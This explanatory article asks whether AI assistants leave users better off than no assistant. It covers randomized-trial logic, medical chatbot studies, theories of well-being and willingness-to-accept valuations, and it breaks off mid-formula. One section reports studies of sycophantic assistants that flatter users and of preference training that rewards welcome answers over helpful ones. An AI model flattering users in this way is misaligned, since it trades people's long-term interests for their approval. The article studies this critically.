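# Measuring Whether AI Assistants Leave Their Users Better Off Than No Assistant

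## Comparing people with and without an assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that people use for help with tasks, questions or personal matters. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, are general, while others serve one purpose, such as tutoring or customer service. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organization, in which 32 percent of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Finding out whether those adults fared better than they would have without AI requires a comparison with people who had no assistant. Deciding what counts as faring better (health, money, happiness, getting what one wants) is a separate problem, and the logic of the comparison is the same for any of these outcomes.

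### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a man with back pain asks an assistant for exercises, and a month later the pain is gone. Back pain often fades within weeks whatever people do, so the exercises may have helped, made no difference, or even slowed his recovery. To tell which, we would need to know how his back would have felt over the same month without the assistant.

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) for the same person's outcome, at the same date, without it. The effect on that person is

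Y(1) − Y(0)

and one of the two terms is always missing. The man with back pain shows his Y(1); his Y(0) is counterfactual, a fact about a month that never happened. Measuring his pain before and after does not supply it. People tend to look for help when things are at their worst, and from there things often improve unaided.

Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't is also difficult because people choose whether to use one. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both.

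A randomized trial gets around this, for averages. Researchers take a pool of people and let chance decide who gets the assistant. A coin toss has no connection with age, health or motivation, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and the differences due to luck tend to shrink as the groups grow. The average outcome in the group with the assistant then estimates the average Y(1) for the whole pool, and the average in the other group estimates the average Y(0). That is enough, because

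average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

and the right-hand side does not require any one person to show both outcomes. The individual effects stay hidden, though. An average effect of zero is what researchers would find if the assistant did nothing for anybody, and also if it raised half the scores by ten points and lowered the other half by ten.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

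Many people who are offered an assistant never open it. In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 people who sleep badly are randomly split into two groups of 1,000. One group is offered an assistant that gives advice on sleep, and the other has no access to it. A month later, everyone fills in a sleep-quality scale from 0 to 100. The group offered the assistant averages 53, and the other group averages 50. Of the 1,000 people offered the assistant, 600 used it, a take-up of 60 percent.

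The effect of access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. Here it is 53 − 50 = 3 points. A health service deciding whether to hand out the assistant would want this number, since some of its patients will not use it either.

The effect of use, also known as the local average treatment effect, is the average effect on people who used the assistant because it was offered to them. If the assistant doesn't affect the sleep of people who never open it, the 400 who ignored it added nothing to the gain. The 600 users then account for the whole gain of 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 points, an average of 5 points each. Dividing the effect of access by take-up gives the same result, 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5.

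Skipping the division and comparing the 600 users directly with the 400 non-users can give a misleading result. The following averages are one possible set that fits the example and shows the problem.

| Average sleep score | Would use it if offered (60%) | Would not (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the assistant | 57 | 47 | 53 |
| Not offered it | 52 | 47 | 50 |
| Difference | 5 | 0 | 3 |

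In the bottom group, the researchers see only the average score of 50, because nobody knows which of those people would have used the assistant if offered it. In the top group, they see users scoring 10 points higher than non-users. Half of that gap would exist without the assistant, because people who try a sleep assistant would have scored 52 anyway, compared with 47 for the rest.

The division gives the right answer only if several assumptions hold. The researchers must have assigned the offer at random. The offer must affect outcomes only by getting people to use the assistant. If a reminder message by itself sends people to bed earlier, the 400 who declined also benefit, and 5 points overstates the assistant's effect. No one in the second group can have the assistant. If some do, the researchers divide by the difference in take-up between the groups, and must also assume that the offer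 discourages no one from using the assistant. Finally, there must be no spillovers, meaning that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Even if all this holds, the 5 points describe the effect only on people who take up such an offer, not what the assistant would do for the 400 who declined it.

To compare effects on different outcomes, such as a sleep scale and an exam, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If sleep scores have an SD of 20 points, a 3-point effect of access to an assistant is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 SD. That would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 56th percentile.

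A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If the trial were repeated many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true effect about 95 times in 100. For the effect of access on sleep, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. When an interval includes "no effect", the trial hasn't established whether access helps or harms. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers in Kenya randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without help from a language model, the technology behind AI assistants, and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 percent in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing) were 0.77 times as high with the model.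 The interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes both a 45 percent reduction in the odds and an 8 percent increase.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran an experiment similar to the sleep example at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in mid-2025, patients who booked online with participating physicians had a 50 percent chance of getting a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1 percent) of the 5,828 visits for which it was offered. Offering it lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. The corresponding effects of using the chatbot are a 27-point decrease in prescriptions and a 16-point increase in tests.

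Because so few patients took up the chatbot, the division multiplies the estimate by almost six, along with any bias from violated assumptions. Chen and colleagues could check one assumption, that physicians did not change how they treated all their patients. They had kept a third of the physicians out of the scheme, and patients without the chatbot fared the same whether or not their physician was also seeing patients who had it. This suggests the assumption held. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the patients with access were better off, because fewer prescriptions can mean either less overtreatment or missed care.

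### Compared with what?

A no-assistant comparison compares people who have an assistant with similar people who have none and use whatever else they normally would. Much published research on assistants uses a different comparison, which is sometimes called a "control."

Evaluations often compare an assistant with an older version. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compared two Infermedica products that advise people where to seek care: a structured questionnaire and a newer chat interface built on the same reasoning engine. Such a comparison can show how a product has changed between generations.

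Researchers also compare one assistant under different instructions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five ways of discussing symptoms with a language model, some of which had the model ask follow-up questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Users of two specially instructed chatbots more often felt ready for their doctor's appointment than the control group, which used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The trial therefore doesn't show whether any of the chatbots prepared patients better than writing down some questions on their own.

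*SymptomAI* also had clinicians judge the model's lists of possible diagnoses against lists from other clinicians. That comparison is right if the assistant will replace a clinician. But for someone with a fever at midnight and nobody to call, an assistant could be much worse than a doctor and still help a great deal.

Companies' routine tests belong with the version comparisons. A company shows version A to some users and version B to others, at random, and keeps whichever does better. Write A, B and N for the average outcome with version A, with version B and with no assistant. The test measures B − A. The effect of having version B rather than nothing is

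B − N = (B − A) + (A − N)

and the test contains no information about the last term. Suppose 65 percent of users solve their problem with version A and 70 percent with version B. If 60 percent would have solved it with no assistant, both versions help. If 75 percent would have, both do harm and the company has picked the less harmful one. The test result is identical in the two cases, and a million more users would not separate them. Nor would ten further rounds of testing, since each winner has beaten only its predecessor. Somebody has to go without.

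People without an assistant still have search engines, friends, pharmacists and doctors, so the effect of an assistant depends on how good those are and can differ between two towns or two years. The patients in Sichuan were mostly rural and had little experience of digital technology, which kept AI use outside the trial low. Elsewhere, a control group that uses Google today may well read an AI's answer in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the medical answers in these summaries. Researchers can forbid the control group to use them, but then the group is no longer doing what people normally do.

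### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

People often use AI assistants to work out what a medical problem might be and where to seek help for it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how people did this with and without an assistant. The team, mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

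The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chat interface to a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. AI answers in search results were still uncommon at the time. Each participant responded to up to two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

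| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47 percent comes from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, an account of the trial by the German technology site heise. Bean and colleagues found that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the models' users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). They found no significant difference between any model's users and the control group on the course of action.

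People who used models that were right more than nine times in ten thus did worse than people with a search engine. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because participants left out details. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct, and 38.7 percent of the conditions in participants' answers were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

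Tests without people would not have revealed this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and they did well in different scenarios than real people did.

Bean and colleagues conclude in their summary of the trial that people are "better off not using chatbots," which is a stronger claim than the results support. The groups did equally well at choosing between staying at home and calling an ambulance, the choice that decides what care a person gets. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to read about invented symptoms, so the trial measured their accuracy on a task, not effects on their health. Everyone in the model groups had to consult the model at least once, including people who would never have chosen to, so the effect could be different for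 people who seek out an assistant.

The usual objection to the Oxford trial is that all three of its models have long since been overtaken. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical tests but doubt that users would necessarily benefit. A general practitioner who worked on the trial adds, in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Some of the newer evidence can't settle the question because it doesn't involve patients. In one test, relayed by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, was given 60 written cases, and its advice was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. Because no patients took part, the test has the same weakness that the Oxford team exposed. An assistant that asked better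 questions might well close part of the gap. *SymptomAI* tested an assistant that asks follow-up questions, but all five of its groups had an assistant, so it can't show how people would have done without one.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* tests the Oxford question again in a larger trial. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 to compare a language model with ordinary internet search. According to the registration by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, the trial also compares people's answers with their first guesses, made without any help. That would show whether searching and chatting each improve on what people already know, and which helps more.

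The user's knowledge may matter as much as the model's. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. The cases were different from Oxford's, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognize a good suggestion in a list, both of which the Oxford participants struggled to do.

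## What "better off" can mean

The researchers in Sichuan showed that a chatbot changed how often doctors prescribed drugs and ordered tests. To tell whether the patients were better off, they would also have needed a view of what is good for a patient, which philosophers call a theory of well-being. Such a theory concerns what makes a life go well for the person living it, not what makes that person useful or morally admirable. It covers only what is good in itself, so it leaves out money, which is good for people because of what they can do with it.

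Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. When researchers choose which outcome to measure in a study of assistants, they lean toward one of these theories, often without saying so.

### Feeling well

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, held that a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration. The main argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit people who get no enjoyment from it.

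The standard objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. Someone on the machine might be convinced that they were writing a great novel. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is a poor guide. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so they end up happier if they care about novels and friends for their own sake. The reluctance to plug in may be a by-product of that useful habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as the hedonist's best reply and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

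### Getting what one wants

According to desire theories, people are better off when what they want happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes how economists came to this view. In 1920 Arthur Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of mind, and used money only as an indirect way to measure them. Later economists, who could observe choices but not feelings, began to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

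The philosopher Peter Railton gave what may be the best argument for desire theories. He held that what is good for people must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware of it. It would be strange to claim that a gift benefited someone if it doesn't appeal to them and never will.

But people want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a free and highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes suffering if the addict skips a dose. Every morning the addict wants the drug badly and gets it. If satisfying more desires makes a life better, everyone has a reason to become addicted.

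Many desire theorists therefore count only the wants that a person would endorse on reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and what each option would be like. This excludes a craving for cherry pie in someone who doesn't know they're allergic to it. If a monk has lived in a monastery since early childhood and wants to stay because he can't picture any other life, his wish counts only if he would still endorse it knowing what other lives are like. This version is attractive because it corrects people's mistakes by their own standards.

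But informed people can have odd wants too. John Rawls imagined a brilliant person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and more information might not change that person's mind. James Griffin raised a different problem: he might love caviar if he had educated his palate, but he hasn't, so giving him caviar now doesn't benefit him. One repair is to ask what Griffin's informed self would want for Griffin as he is. That informed self might despise him, though. If philosophers stipulate that it wishes him well, Heathwood points out, the definition becomes circular, because it defines what is good for Griffin as whatever someone who wants what is good for him would want him to have.

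### Having things that are good in themselves

According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The argument for this view goes back to Aristotle, who observed that people desire things because they think they are good. For example, a would-be novelist wants to write a great novel because she thinks it is worth writing, and would find it odd to hear that it is valuable to her only because she wants to write it. Desire theorists reply that nearly everyone wants knowledge and friends, which would explain why these look like universal goods.

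Critics usually call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither like nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge benefits only those who enjoy or want it. Others add autonomy to the list. Someone can also consistently believe that poetry is good for everybody and that nobody should make anyone read it.

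### From accounts to measures

| Account | Measures that fit it |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Mood, sampled daily or several times a day |
| Desire theory | Choices, and what people would pay for a product or accept to give it up |
| Desires endorsed on reflection | Later regret, progress toward the person's own goals, life satisfaction |
| Objective list | Test scores, health, friendships |

Some measures don't clearly belong to one account of well-being. Income is a means to an end on every account. Loneliness matters to a hedonist because it hurts, but it is also a sign of missing friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that many psychologists who study life satisfaction assume some kind of hedonism. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that researches well-being, argues that being satisfied with one's life amounts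 to having one's desires about that life as a whole fulfilled.

The choice of measure can determine the result. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks. These users became less lonely than a comparison group that abstained for one day, but there was no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological well-being. Someone who includes friendship on the list of goods that make a life go well would count the drop in loneliness against assistants, while a hedonist would find little evidence for or against them.

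### Survey questions and their weaknesses

The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, recommends asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" when measuring well-being with a single question. People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Statisticians report the average and the share of people with low life satisfaction, defined as an answer of 4 or less. For mood, people rate how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm and sad. Each feeling has its own scale from 0 to 10 because a person can be both happy and sad in one day.

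The psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published the *Satisfaction with Life Scale* in 1985. It has five statements, among them "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the ratings add up to a score from 5 to 35 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). Someone who answers 5 every time scores 25, or "slightly satisfied." A few weeks with or without a chatbot are unlikely to alter what people would change if they could live their lives over, so a short trial can easily show no effect on this scale.

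The answers also depend on how researchers ask. People report higher well-being by phone than in person, and the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) warns against asking about life satisfaction right after questions on income or politics. The OECD's mood questions ask about the previous day, which may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD considers them unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A smaller trial can partly make up for this by asking the same people on many days, as Zhao and colleagues did.

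People also use rating scales differently. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) asked more than 3,000 people to rate things that should get the same answer from everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. People who gave higher ratings to these things also tended to rate their own lives higher. This matters less in a randomized trial, because random assignment spreads high raters across both groups. But random assignment doesn't help if the assistant changes how people use the scale. After a month with an assistant that is always patient, a user might give a 6 to the same friendships that used to get an 8.

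The steps on a satisfaction scale may also be unequal. Suppose half of an assistant's users go from 3 to 5 and the other half from 10 to 9. The average score rises by half a point. But if the step from 9 to 10 stands for three times as much satisfaction as each of the lower steps, average satisfaction has fallen by half of a lower step. Bond and Lang (2019) concluded in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness from such answers without further assumptions will probably never hold.

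To test how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, recalculated the results of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About 60 percent of the results change sign under some spacing of the steps, however extreme, but only about 25 percent do so under a plausible one, since most people use scales almost evenly. Results that only just reach statistical significance, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, are the most likely to change sign. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The fall in loneliness during the two weeks without AI is in that range, with a p-value of 0.03.

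### Four invented cases

A student uses an assistant to write an essay. The essay is better than the one she would have written alone, but she learns less. On an objective list that includes knowledge, she is worse off. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what she wanted. If she is taking the course only because her nursing degree requires it, she may be better off, and she might still endorse her choice on reflection. A hedonist would weigh the pleasant evening she gained against any unhappiness that knowing less causes her later. On all of these views, the essay's grade is not enough to determine whether she is better off, because it reflects what she and the assistant can do together.

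Suppose a man talks to an assistant every night and feels that it understands him. He becomes less content with his friends, who interrupt and forget things. His mood might be better overall, since the good hours with the assistant could outweigh the duller ones with friends. On the objective list, he has lost something if the friendships have become worse, but not if he has only become harder to please. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who discussed personal matters with a flattering assistant for three weeks were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of a neutral assistant. They spent no less time with others, so a study that counted only hours with friends would have missed the change.

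A woman might be willing to pay $30 a month to keep using a chatbot that makes her lonelier. Her willingness to pay indicates a benefit and a loneliness scale indicates a harm, and both measurements can be accurate. As with Parfit's addict, the $30 may reflect how unpleasant stopping would be rather than how much she gains by continuing. Researchers could tell her about the effect on her loneliness and ask again. If she still wants to pay, a desire theorist has to accept that the habit may be good for her, while an objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good can say she is making a mistake.

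Suppose an office worker answers a fifth more letters per day with an assistant, but his hours and pay stay the same. Unless the work has become more pleasant or more interesting, he is no better off on any of these accounts. A productivity study would still record a benefit, but that benefit would go to his employer.

### When to measure, and how to add people up

Every study also has to choose when to measure whether users are better off. The student who is ahead when she hands in the essay may be behind by the final exam. Some effects take time to appear. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks after their experiment ended, the group that had given up AI for longer felt more competent and autonomous than the comparison group. The difference had not been significant at the end of the experiment. Other effects fade as people get used to a change.

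Studies tend to lose more participants the longer they wait to follow up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37 percent) replied. If people who were doing badly were less likely to reply, the results would make users look healthier than they were. The study used a statistical correction, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

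Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the results for different people. Suppose an assistant changes the life satisfaction of 1,000 users as follows.

| | Users | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 900 | 7 | 8 |
| The others | 100 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Across the 1,000 users, gains total 900 points and losses total 400, so users gain half a point on average, but one in ten is badly harmed. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, would welcome the assistant. Many egalitarians give priority to people who are worse off. Anyone who thinks a point lost here matters more than 2.25 times as much as a point gained would reject the assistant.

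Averages alone would hide the harm, which is one reason to follow the OECD's advice and also report the share of people below a threshold. In this example, nobody scores 4 or less without the assistant, and 10 percent do with it. In a large randomized trial, that difference would show that the assistant had harmed at least one user in ten. But some harm wouldn't show up at any threshold. If 900 users went from 7 to 8 and 100 went from 8 to 7, the group with the assistant would have more 8s and fewer 7s, just as if nobody had lost.

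Researchers can look for harm in particular groups, such as teenagers or people who were already lonely, but Li and colleagues caution that this can also mislead. A team that tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm even if the assistant affects nobody. Naming a few groups before seeing the data reduces that risk.

### Should developers optimize for well-being?

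Developers train assistants partly on which of two answers people prefer. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this works for code and summaries but not for advice about people's lives, where the most welcome answer may not be the most helpful. It gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth. A rating of any single answer would not reflect that effect.

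They propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. It would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. To test the mode, companies would contact consenting users days or weeks later, ask about regret, clarity and progress toward their goals, and give them established questionnaires such as the *Satisfaction with Life Scale*. If the answers proved to be valid measures, developers could also train on them.

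The obvious objection is that a company would then be deciding what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that people would choose the mode themselves, could see what it aims at and could leave at any time. They admit that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit both. A company that trains for approval has already chosen what to give its users, which also supports their position.

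Consent is a good answer when the assistant pursues goals the user has stated, because the user has set the standard. It is a weaker answer when the developer picks the standard. The easiest training signal the paper suggests is a score for single answers, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. Someone at the company would have to decide that this is good for people, including those who only want a straight answer, and how much weight to give it against other aims.

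Asking users later how they are doing also doesn't compare them with people who had no assistant. To learn whether the mode leaves people better off, a company would have to offer it to a randomly chosen group of volunteers, have the rest go without an assistant, and follow both groups for the same length of time.

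## What users would have to be paid to give up assistants

Taking assistants away from people to see how they fare is slow and expensive. Economists have a quicker method: asking users how much money would make up for the loss. As a measure of well-being, this sum fits desire theories better than hedonism.

### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for a product and its price. Someone who would pay up to $25 a month for a $20 assistant has a surplus of $5. If the assistant is free, the surplus is the full $25. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts products at their price, so it leaves out most of what people gain from free ones.

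For products people already have, economists prefer to measure willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product for a stated time. WTA is net of the product's price, since a subscriber who gives up an assistant also saves the fee. It is usually higher than willingness to pay, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, and because most people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

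### A price for a month without AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who use generative AI, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month starting the next morning in exchange for one amount of money, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

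The question covers all AI tools, so respondents can't assume they would switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. Their answers therefore compare having an assistant with having none, though they only imagine going without. Respondents estimate their own Y(1) − Y(0), the individual effect that no trial can observe, and weigh it against the money.

A single answer reveals little about one person, since a woman who accepts $50 might also have accepted $5. But because chance assigned the offers, the share accepting each one shows how WTA varies among users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit model to the answers. This is a curve that gives the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars:

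probability of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The researchers choose the values of α and β that best fit the answers. A larger β means acceptance rises faster as the offer grows.

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. The probability of accepting an offer p is one half when α + β ln p = 0, so the median is e^(−α/β). In March 2026, the median was $11.48.

The mean takes one more step. A user whose WTA is $30 would refuse every offer below $30, and so counts as a refusal for each of those 30 dollars. Adding up the share of users who would refuse, dollar by dollar, therefore gives the average WTA. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stopped adding at $500, their highest offer, and got a mean of $124.50. They took the number of users from a separate survey, in which 56 percent of adults used generative AI, and applied that share to Americans aged 18 to 64:

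$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

For comparison, they cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. By these figures, AI is worth far more to users than they pay for it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the estimate on a web page. Nguyen reports a surplus of $183 billion for July 2026 in *What is generative AI worth?*, up 58 percent from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from having more users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

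### Why the mean is so far above the median

The mean is almost eleven times the median. The two published figures imply that β is about 0.41, and we can use that value to work out the rest of the curve for March 2026.

| Offer for a month without AI | Users who would refuse it, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

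Half of users would give up AI for about the price of lunch, but a large minority would turn down hundreds of dollars. The part of the curve between $100 and $500 contributes about $86 of the $124.50. How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. Other things being equal, regular users' median willingness to accept (WTA) is about $37 higher than infrequent users'.

In the survey, 12 percent of respondents refused $500. The cap sets their price at $500, so they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. Their actual prices might range from $600 to more than $50,000. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because any higher valuations would raise the mean.

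The cap determines much of the result. When β is below 1, the sum of refusals grows without limit as the cap rises. If the same curve continued to $1,000, the mean would be about $200 and the annual total about $280 billion. The curve also overstates how many people refused $500 (18 percent instead of 12), so the mean could be too high even with the cap. The $172 billion is therefore a rough figure, and it would have been different if the researchers had chosen another top offer.

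The median is much less sensitive to extreme answers than the mean, but the paper gives two medians for 2025, $3.39 in its results table and $2.27 in the text. By March 2026 the median had risen about threefold if the first figure is right, or about fivefold if the second is. The discrepancy doesn't affect the totals, which use the mean.

### From needing payment to being better off

Suppose the figures are exactly right. To conclude from them that assistants leave their users better off, one has to assume three things:

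1. People would really make the choices they report.
2. They know how the product affects them.
3. The price they ask does not depend on other people using the product.

Nobody in the survey had to give up their assistant. Respondents typically spent just over three minutes on the whole questionnaire, and a person who clicks "no" to $500 might accept it if the offer were real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which economists call hypothetical bias, but reply that the bias is probably similar in both surveys, so the change over time is more informative than the level. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018) also reports that choice experiments of this kind show convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. A better check is to pay people to actually give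 up the product. Researchers have done this with social media, and many users turn down real money to keep a free app. It would be surprising if no AI users did the same, but the $124.50 figure could still be far from what they would accept.

### What Facebook users learned from a month away

It is harder to check whether users know what a product does to them, because this requires comparing their valuation with what happens when they stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for Facebook. They paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with the comparison group, these users spent less time online and more time seeing friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news, held less polarized political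 views and reported higher well-being.

People who had demanded payment to leave Facebook felt better without it. After the month, they used it less and asked for less money to stay away again. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual estimates of consumer surplus may be too high. Perhaps the users had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Or they may have judged correctly, and a month away weakened the habit that made quitting unpleasant. In that case, part of the original price was compensation for the unpleasantness of quitting, as with Parfit's addict.

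Economists can defend the valuations in two ways. First, even after a month without Facebook, people still wanted substantial sums to stay off it, so the correction reduces the surplus but doesn't remove it. Second, people may want things other than a good mood. The users who left Facebook knew less about the news, and someone who cares about being informed could reasonably accept being a little less happy in exchange.

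Users of AI may also overlook some of its effects. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users $40 a week to go without AI, and the users became less lonely. Most people probably don't think of loneliness when they put a price on a month without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimate is "not a full welfare analysis" and that it omits several things, including addiction and the loss of expertise. But they also give reasons why people might ask for too little. Respondents may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service, and a year without AI might be more than twelve times as bad as a month.

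### Products that people would prefer nobody had

A teenager may want TikTok mainly because all her friends are on it. She would demand payment to leave alone, but might be happier if the app had never existed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap. They tested for it in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students.

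The students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers drew an offer at random, and anyone who had asked for no more than the offer received it in full and had to deactivate. Asking for more than their true price would not raise a student's payment, but could make them miss an offer they would have accepted. The researchers then asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together, themselves included. They promised to carry this out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

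| Average valuation, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 to its average user in this sample, but the same people would on average pay to be rid of it. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

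To see how both valuations can be correct, write u(1, X) for what a person gets from using the product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for what the person gets from not using it. The usual surplus is

u(1, X) − u(0, X)

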